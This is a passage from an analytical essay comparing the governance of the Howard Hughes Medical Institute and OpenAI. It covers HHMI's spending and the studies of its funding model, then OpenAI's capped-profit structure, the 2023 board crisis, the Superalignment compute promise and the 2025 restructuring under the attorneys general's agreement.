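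Brinkley gives spending figures for most of the period. The 1973 figure below follows from his remark that the institute was spending a hundred times as much by 1986. The last figure is from Greene's *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*.

| Year | Spending on medical research | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Under $45,000 | Hughes |
| 1973 | About $1.8 million | Hughes |
| 1981 | $18 million | Executive Committee, with the lawsuit pending |
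| 1982 | $39.5 million | Executive Committee |
| 1983 | $56 million | Executive Committee |
| 1986 | Over $180 million | New trustees, after the sale of Hughes Aircraft |
| 1987 | About $200 million | New trustees |

Spending tripled between 1981 and 1983, before any of the new trustees took office, so they can't be credited with the whole change. According to Brinkley, the institute's officers hoped the extra money would help sway the judge. Spending then roughly tripled again, more slowly, over the next three years.

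The later increase depended on selling the aircraft company. In January 1985 the trustees decided that they had a legal duty of prudence to diversify, because all the charity's wealth was in one firm. They were also under pressure from the IRS, which had long contended that HHMI did too little research to deserve its special status. The IRS's case would eventually have forced a sale anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). General Motors outbid Ford and Boeing with an offer of about $5.2 billion, roughly half of it in cash.

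Tax law required medical research organisations to spend 3.5% of their endowment each year. For a $5.2 billion endowment, that was $182 million, almost exactly what HHMI was expecting to spend in 1986. Once the trustees had turned the company into an endowment, the tax rule strongly influenced how fast they spent it. The $56 million HHMI spent in 1983 was about 1% of what the aircraft company later proved to be worth.

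HHMI settled with the IRS in 1987. It promised an extra $500 million over ten years, or $50 million a year on top of the $200 million it was already spending. In return, it could fund fellowships and science education outside its own laboratories. Thorn welcomed the deal because the IRS had fixed the amount but let the institute spend it on the areas of science that interested it.

The institute's fields of research changed much less than its budget. Before the court ruled, it focused on genetics, immunology and metabolic regulation, and had added neuroscience in about 1983. Fredrickson kept all four. The number of scientists rose steeply, from about 60 at 11 hospitals in 1981 (The Harvard Crimson, 1981) to 300 at 22 sites five years later. Fredrickson had also begun to replace the old network of personal recommendations with rigorous searches for talent while still a consultant under the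 Executive Committee.

The new board's supervision is a clearer break with the past. Hughes had been the only trustee, so the board had no one else who could remove him. In June 1987 the new board forced out Fredrickson, himself a trustee for life, after a New York law firm spent six months reviewing the institute's affairs. In *HHMI*, Cowen reported budget overruns and irregular purchasing, which trustees and officials blamed on the improper role that Fredrickson's wife played at the institute.

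### Paying for people rather than projects

Most US medical scientists depend on NIH grants for particular projects. The standard grant, the R01, funds work that the applicant has described in detail beforehand. HHMI instead picks scientists, pays their salaries and part of their laboratories' costs, and largely lets them choose their own experiments. The scientists stay at their host universities.

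The blog Nintil compares HHMI's terms with those of the NIH's R01 grant. An HHMI candidate submits a CV and a research summary of about 3,000 words, while a sample R01 application is more than five times that length. An HHMI term nominally lasts seven years. More than 80% of investigators win renewal, so the median scientist has the institute's support for 16 years. Those who are not renewed get two more years of money while they look for funding elsewhere. An R01 holder who applies for renewal has roughly a 30% chance of getting it. Eric Kandel, who studied memory in sea snails, told Brinkley that under the NIH he would have worried about losing support if he had no results within a year or two.

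The arrangement is partly a result of tax law. Before 1953, Hughes had already chosen to work through university medical schools, on the advice of a Rockefeller Foundation official. But a medical research organisation has to do research itself, so HHMI had to employ scientists rather than simply hand out grants. Its non-profit category therefore helped shape how the science was organised, though it did not affect the choice between genetics and immunology.

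The head office had some formal power over investigators because the institute employed them. Cahill asked them to send him a copy of every manuscript they submitted for publication and to get approval for applications to outside funders. Some were "far less" good about complying than others, and he was still wondering how to tighten the system.

### The comparison with NIH grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether these terms change the science. Economic theory, some of it Manso's own, predicts that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

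A simple comparison would overstate HHMI's effect, because it recruits people who have already done outstanding work. The economists therefore weighted the comparison group toward prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI's recruits. After this adjustment, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, which the economists defined as papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment, allowing for age.

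Suppose a group of comparison scientists publishes 100 papers, of which 10 are hits and 20 are flops. On the study's estimates, similar scientists at HHMI would publish 139 papers, with about 20 hits and 27 flops. Flops make up about a fifth of the papers in both cases, while hits rise from 10% to 14%. HHMI scientists' papers were therefore no more likely to flop, which slightly weakens the claim that they took more risks. Still, if the appointment had simply made all their work better, a smaller share of their papers should have been flops.

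The evidence on research topics supports the same conclusion. HHMI investigators used newer keywords than the comparison group, and their keywords were more likely to change after the appointment. A wider range of journals cited their work. These differences are roughly what one would expect if the investigators had moved into unfamiliar topics.

Nintil doubts that the study's statistical adjustment can make the two groups comparable. Before their appointments, HHMI's recruits already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison scientists, on average. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, a rise of only 16%. These figures are unadjusted, but the gap between 16% and the adjusted estimate of 96% shows how much the result depends on the adjustment. The most successful scientist in the comparison group ended with 38 such papers and the most successful at HHMI with 144,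 although the comparison group was five times larger. HHMI's selectors interview candidates, and may well see promise that publication records don't show.

Nintil also faults the paper for giving three years as the typical length of an NIH R01 grant, when fewer than a tenth are that short. The economists had pooled grants going back to 1960. If an ordinary R01 lasts five years and an HHMI term lasts seven, HHMI is more patient than the NIH mostly in how it handles renewal.

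Prestige might explain part of the result, since other scientists may cite a paper because its author has an HHMI appointment. Azoulay and other co-authors tested this with papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment, whose quality could no longer change. In *The HHMI Bump*, Grant puts the gain at 12% more citations than expected, across more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators, and the effect soon faded. A gain this small can still have a larger effect on the number of highly cited papers. If doubling the citation threshold excludes three-quarters of the papers that met it, 12% more citations would lift about 25% more papers over a fixed threshold, which would still leave most of the 96% unexplained.

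Funding is harder to rule out as an explanation for the extra hits. Nintil puts an HHMI appointment at about $1 million a year, and investigators can also hold NIH grants, so some of those hits may have come from larger laboratories.

Later research on other funders has had mixed results. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found that early-career scientists who won grants from the European Research Council, a large public funder, did riskier work than those who had applied and failed. The study found no such effect among advanced researchers. In Japan, competitive project grants were associated with more novel work than internal block funding was, at least among high-status scientists. This suggests that freeing scientists from project applications does not always produce more original science.

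Even if the 96% figure is right, it doesn't show whether ownership matters, because both groups worked mainly in universities and neither HHMI nor the NIH has shareholders. The study compares two ways of paying academic scientists, and a government agency can copy the better one. The NIH has done so on a small scale. Since 2004 its Pioneer Award has funded individuals for five years at a time, on terms close to HHMI's, though MIT News expected only seven scientists to receive one in 2010.

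The NIH may not have gone further because its money comes from Congress. In 1986 the NIH's director conceded that its scientists had to justify their work at very short intervals and so tended to take fewer risks. Fredrickson, a former director, complained about how much of the budget Congress earmarked. HHMI's trustees did not answer to a legislature and could apply the more patient terms to everyone they funded.

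### What the endowment bought

HHMI no longer depends on any one company, as it did before 1985 and as the OpenAI Foundation still largely does. In the year to August 2025, it spent $846.5 million on medical research (HHMI, 2025), roughly one and a half times the 1987 level after inflation. Its total expenses were about $1.05 billion, or 4% of what it owned at the start of the year. Its investments brought in three times that amount, and its net assets reached $27.6 billion.

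An institute in that position can enter a new field without anyone else's approval, while a laboratory on yearly grants would have to find a funder who already wanted the same thing. In 2024 HHMI committed $500 million over ten years to AI in biology, starting at Janelia, its research campus in Virginia. That averages $50 million a year, about 6% of its current research spending.

Of the four predictions, weak accountability has the best support, at least up to Hughes's death. A charity with a generous purpose and a strict charter did very little for two decades, and tax officials and an attorney general eventually forced a change. But Fama and Jensen's reasoning implies that the danger is greatest after a donor dies, and Hughes was alive and in charge for most of that time. HHMI improved once he had died and several trustees could check one another.

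The case also fits the prediction that money decides. A large endowment gave HHMI the freedom that Pfeffer and Salancik would expect, and its biggest increases in spending followed a lawsuit, a sale and a tax rule, while its legal form stayed the same. Ownership mattered mainly because nobody could inherit the shares. Doctors and scientists chose the topics under Hughes, the committee and the new trustees. There is no sign that any of the three tried to overrule them, so the case cannot show whether the staff would have kept control in a dispute.

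## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: a non-profit laboratory takes investors

OpenAI, the laboratory that later built ChatGPT, opened as a non-profit in December 2015. Unlike HHMI, which ended up with an endowment large enough to pay for everything it does, OpenAI started with little more than its donors' promises of money. Within four years it had investors, and within eight its board had fired the chief executive and reinstated him.

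### The founding promises

In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Elon Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

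In private, the founders treated openness as temporary. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a January 2016 exchange in which Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that sharing everything was, for the time being, the right strategy for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The public announcement also left some room for less openness. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted a sentence about distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

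Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed in June 2015 that five people should decide how to use the technology. He thought whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be one of them. By 2019 Altman was OpenAI's chief executive and sat on its board with two other employees.

The mission helped with hiring. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make his new staff large counteroffers, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. One of these researchers, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The founders also received a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, so they sacrificed less than their salaries suggest. Some still seem to have given up far more than the 20–30% of pay that the biologists in Stern's study gave up for scientific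 freedom.

### Why donations were not enough

Much of the evidence on money comes from emails that became public through Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI chose many of them to show that Musk had once favoured a for-profit company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Still, the founders wrote the messages about computing years before the lawsuit, when they had no obvious reason to exaggerate to one another.

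In February 2016 Sutskever thought that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas from talented people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, in an update that OpenAI later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). He explained that until recently a large cluster had let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) on a single experiment, so a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger.

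Through its work on Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five, OpenAI had learned that its research needed a lot of computing power. Even on the much simpler one-against-one version, each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He believed OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, with less than $10 billion of hardware.

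Donors could have paid for what Sutskever wanted for the coming year, but not $10 billion. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) put its total donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. That is roughly $135 million, or seven times Sutskever's figure, but $10 billion was more than 70 times that total. Fortune (2019) pointed out that OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because many corporate laboratories belonged to companies that sold cloud computing, so they didn't pay market rates for it.

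OpenAI's need for investors therefore followed from its decision to compete with Google. Sutskever's list of requirements began with having the best AI results every year. A non-profit that studied smaller systems could have relied on donations for some time. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its new structure, Altman told Musk that it had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

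Greg Brockman, another founder, had reported in a January 2018 email that the rich people he approached were willing to donate but much more interested in investing. He also urged his colleagues to try their best to remain a non-profit, because he thought it gave them the moral high ground.

By then they had spent months negotiating over a company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and in September 2017 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk could end up with sole control of AGI. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied by email that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, which put its payroll at risk even though, as a donor, he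 had no right to the charity's profits. Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. Musk left the board in February 2018.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced its solution in March 2019: a limited partnership, a type of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the returns. According to *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the original non-profit was the general partner, and its board controlled the new company. Investors and employees were limited partners. Most of the staff, around 100 people, moved to the company.

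Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. According to a 2022 message intended for Musk, which OpenAI later published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

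The cap limited what each investor could earn. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million and reaches the cap at $1 billion. The non-profit receives whatever the stake earns beyond that:

| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|
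| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Very few investments return 100 times the original sum, so in most cases the cap would make no difference. OpenAI argued that AGI would be worth far more than the company would owe investors. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the cap so that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. A restructuring in 2025 removed the cap.

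In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, non-profits cut fewer corners because nobody can take the savings in cash. But OpenAI's employees now held stakes that paid cash. Until those stakes reached their cap, a dollar of extra profit was worth as much to them as to the staff of an ordinary company. The structure therefore removed the profit motive only above the cap, which would take enormous success to reach, and until then the mission depended on the board.

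Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) was sarcastic about the new form and doubted that OpenAI would keep to its stated intentions under it. But the non-profit's board kept its control rights. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion in all by 2023. It held a minority stake in a subsidiary below the partnership and had no seat on the board. Its influence came from being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing.

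### From robot hands to language models

In June 2017 OpenAI's main projects were software to play the video game Dota, a robotic hand, software that could learn new games quickly, and virtual creatures that improved by fighting one another. Researchers studied language mainly by trying to get these simulated agents to invent one. None of these projects had an obvious customer. That August OpenAI's software beat some of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota.

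Eighteen months after that first update, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language. He hoped for good short stories and a dialogue program within a year. He also planned one last Dota tournament, after which OpenAI would consider that research complete. In February 2019, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs.

Microsoft's money gave OpenAI a further reason to work on language. The journalist Karen Hao tells the story in *Empire of AI*, which is based on more than 300 interviews and summarised in China Entrepreneur magazine's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Several Microsoft executives had agreed to an initial investment, but OpenAI's game-playing software and robotic hand had not convinced Bill Gates. He wanted a research assistant that could read books, understand scientific concepts and answer questions about them. GPT-2 was the closest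 thing OpenAI had, so its researchers decided to train a larger model on more data to win him over.

This is unusually direct evidence of an investor's preferences affecting a laboratory's work, and it happened before the investor had paid. OpenAI had already built GPT-2 and was pleased with it, so the evidence doesn't show that Microsoft caused the turn to language. The robotics team kept working after the deal and trained its robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube in October 2019. OpenAI disbanded the team within the next two years. Zaremba, who had led it, explained that progress was much faster in fields with plenty of data, which is a scientific reason as well as a commercial one.

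OpenAI's turn to products contradicted an earlier statement more plainly. In March 2019 it said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to put off deciding how to make money until it had created safe AGI. Fifteen months later it began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and a paid version soon after. Some researchers under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had been uneasy since 2019. According to Hao, they found that Microsoft had more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had led them to expect.

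### What OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI started to become less open before it had investors. When it presented GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. OpenAI said the delay gave outsiders time to study the risks. Many researchers complained that it was seeking publicity or making its work harder to check.

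Irpan, a machine learning researcher who wrote about OpenAI's restructuring the day after it was announced, dates it to a month after GPT-2 in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020). OpenAI was therefore still a pure non-profit when it withheld the full GPT-2 model, the first important case of withholding, and its decision followed the reasoning in Sutskever's 2016 email. OpenAI was already looking for investors, so commercial motives could have played some part, but it published the full model nine months later, after it had taken Microsoft's money.

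OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4, in March 2023, than about earlier models. Its technical report gave test results but left out the model's size and design, the computing power and data used to train it, and the training method. OpenAI cited safety and competition as its reasons. The founders had anticipated the safety reason in 2016, but the competitive one is hard to reconcile with a laboratory free of any need for financial return. OpenAI has never released GPT-4 in full.

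### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would be entitled to 20, or five a year if it spread them evenly over the four years. If OpenAI's use had grown to 200 units a year by 2025, those five would be 2.5% of the total.

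The team apparently never received even this share of computing power. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never come close to giving it 20%. Leike had just resigned, writing publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team.

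If a foundation had paid for this computing with a restricted grant, it could have asked for reports and withheld the next instalment. Nobody outside OpenAI had that power. OpenAI's board could have insisted, but most of the directors in office when OpenAI made the promise had left by the end of November 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

By then the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. These three outsiders needed a fourth vote to remove the chief executive, and Sutskever provided it.

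The directors could legally remove Altman without Microsoft's consent, because OpenAI's non-profit had no shareholders who could object and its investors had all signed documents that put the charter first. On Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*), but it gave no examples. Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

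The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon tried to bring Altman back, so on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. These figures come from Phoenix Tech's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, according to China Entrepreneur, and Sutskever signed too, three days after firing Altman. Loyalty, fear for the company's future and money probably all motivated many of them. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around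 $86 billion, and they stood to lose the sale if the company collapsed.

The threat was credible because Microsoft had the processors, the cash and broad rights to use OpenAI's existing technology. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees. Late on Tuesday they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new directors. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

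### The directors' account and their critics

Toner has continued to defend the decision to fire Sam Altman. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the board had acted because of a lack of trust, not over AI safety. She said the board wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She also said that one of the company's lawyers had argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duty if the company fell apart, which she called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Toner answered that the company's collapse could be consistent with the mission.

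Toner had a point about the law, since a charity's directors may have to let a subsidiary fail if it works against the charity's purpose. Her answer understandably appalled many employees, who had built the company and owned part of it.

In May 2024 Toner gave some of the examples that the board had left out. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She also said that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. The ChatGPT example is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI launched it as a modest research preview, using a model similar to those it already sold, and hardly anyone there expected it to become famous. The claim about safety procedures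 is more serious because a board of part-time outsiders can't check such things for itself.

Evidence from other insiders supports the directors on this point. Sutskever and Amodei had kept notes on Altman's conduct. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the two reporters who obtained these and other memos found a long series of alleged deceptions, which some directors had taken as proof that Altman was unfit for his role. In a deposition shown at the 2026 trial, Murati said that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth.

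Murati is also one of the board's most effective critics. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't worked to bring Altman back. Toner said in her own deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew, without realising that she was the wind. If Toner is right, the directors made a serious mistake by appointing an interim chief executive without making sure that she would support them. They also asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular leader with only one vague sentence of explanation.

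A law firm later reviewed Altman's removal for the new board and concluded that his conduct had not required it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the firm's report with anyone inside or outside the company. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the firm investigated.

The writer Gwern Branwen saw the crisis mainly as a fight over who would choose the next directors. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduces, he argued that Altman wanted a lasting majority on the board and was using a page in a paper Toner had co-written, which compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, only as a pretext for pushing her out. Without her, the board would have had three employees and two outsiders. If Sutskever had sided with Altman, the employees could have filled every vacancy with allies.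 Outsiders can't easily take over a board that appoints its own members, but a chief executive who sits on it may need to win only one more vote. Branwen had no first-hand knowledge of the dispute, but his theory would explain why the board had failed for months to agree on new members and why the directors acted so suddenly.

In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that she would of course vote to fire Altman again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) also reports her view that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one trustworthy person. She now argues for different structures that give more people a say. OpenAI's structure had been an attempt at this, but the directors found they could do little with it once the staff and the main investor opposed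 them.

### Which predictions the evidence supports

The prediction that money decides fits this history best. Musk's threat to stop paying, the price of processors and Gates's lack of interest in games all changed what OpenAI did or how it was organised, and Microsoft's job offer in November 2023 gave the staff an alternative to OpenAI. But resource dependence doesn't explain why OpenAI needed so much money. The founders rather than the funders decided to race Google, and OpenAI could have chosen a cheaper research agenda.

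The staff had more power than the board in the end, but they used it to keep their chief executive and their jobs. Research topics were not in dispute. The Superalignment team included some of OpenAI's most senior scientists and still couldn't get its processors. Both cases fit poorly with Glaeser's idea that elite staff direct a non-profit's work towards their own interests. Executives seem to have been in control, with the staff as a decisive ally.

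It is harder to judge whether ownership mattered, because OpenAI changed its legal form in March 2019 and acquired a dominant investor that July, and anything that happened afterwards could be due to either change. The best evidence that ownership mattered is the firing. An ordinary company's board would have been unlikely to remove a successful chief executive without consulting its largest investor, and OpenAI's directors did so without pressure from any funder or court. The firing also counts against the prediction of weak accountability, although by Toner's account the directors had spent years without the information they needed to supervise him.

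## OpenAI since 2024: a foundation that controls a company

OpenAI kept its legal structure after the board crisis of November 2023, but it still needed far more money. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). OpenAI then spent a year negotiating with two state attorneys general over how much power its non-profit would keep.

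### The plan to separate the charity from the company

On December 27, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The non-profit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would pay for the mission, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

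The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared that a rich charity alongside the company would make it easier for OpenAI to become a normal company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, asked in *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of California and Delaware why safeguards that Altman had told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles a year later.

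The campaigners wrote to officials with authority over OpenAI's non-profit, which is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California and so is supervised by both states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice was blunter and credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI still dropped the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely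 to dominate, but not in a world with many.

The reversal is good evidence that the non-profit form can matter. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, neither official could have used charity law to object to a new share structure that its owners wanted. As at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an attorney general intervened where no donor or employee could have. However, the two officials protected the right to choose directors and did not try to influence any line of research.

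### What the non-profit gave up and what it received

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before, and the main differences are these:

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
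|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The non-profit's board managed it | The non-profit would be a minority shareholder | The Foundation appoints the directors and can block some decisions |
| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit | Balanced against profit | Ahead of profit in safety and security decisions, balanced against it in others |
| Non-profit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
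| Control of AGI | Reserved for the non-profit | No special right | No special right |

Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

The Foundation exchanged its old terms for a 26% stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI becomes very profitable in the way other large companies have, the Foundation will be much better off, because the old terms would have given it about 2%. If AGI makes OpenAI worth more than any company in history, the Foundation will get a smaller share than under the old terms, which would have given it everything above the caps.

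The warrant partly makes up for that. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. OpenAI has not published the number of extra shares. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution. The 26% stake has a similar effect, since every grant the Foundation hopes to make depends on the company's value.

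### The California memorandum

Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records in 28 numbered clauses. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

Under clause 2, the Foundation holds all of the company's Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. Under clause 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets, or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

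Other shareholders can remove directors too, though the memorandum does not mention it. Not For Private Gain found the rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. Removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months or choose the replacements. If each share carries one vote, this power is weak for now. With the Foundation's 26% against them, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes, so Microsoft could stop them by abstaining. If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need only three-quarters.

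Clause 8 restores some of the mission's old priority. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on its face the clause also stops a director from approving a risky release because the Foundation's gains would pay for more medical research. In every other decision, the directors balance profit against the mission, as in any PBC.

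Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even when the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

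The committee had much of this power before the memorandum. OpenAI made it an independent body of the board in September 2024 (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The following February, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until any safety concerns were resolved. The memorandum added requirements that the committee stay outside the company and that the attorney general receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

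The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. He can attend its meetings as an observer and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Clause 14 required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 15 calls for a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board judges whether outside interests compromise a director's independence.

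Under clause 19 the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction in its own Class N rights. It must also give notice before either headquarters leaves California. The notice requirement does not give Bonta a veto, but he would have three weeks to read the documents, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and decide whether to go to court. Senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

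No clause in the memorandum covers which questions OpenAI's researchers study, whom the company hires or which papers it lets researchers publish. Of the four levers on a research agenda, the memorandum clearly covers only the release of models. It is less clear whether it covers computing power.

### Who decides if a safety team loses half its processors

Suppose a team at OpenAI studies how to detect deception in AI models and has 10,000 processors. The chief executive proposes to use 5,000 of them to run ChatGPT for paying customers instead. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost a similar contest for computing power before it broke up in 2024.

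Executives normally decide how to share out processors, subject to the company's board. The Foundation's part depends on whether the cut is a safety and security matter. If it is, clause 8 bars the directors from counting the revenue that the 5,000 processors would bring to shareholders. They could still vote for the cut if they honestly thought it was best for the mission, perhaps because the team was leaving processors idle. But under clause 9 the cut would also need the committee's approval, which the committee could refuse even if the company's directors were unanimous.

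If the cut is an ordinary business decision, the directors may weigh the revenue against the mission. The committee has no right to approve or reject it. The Foundation's main remedy is to replace the directors, which would be an extreme response to a dispute over 5,000 processors.

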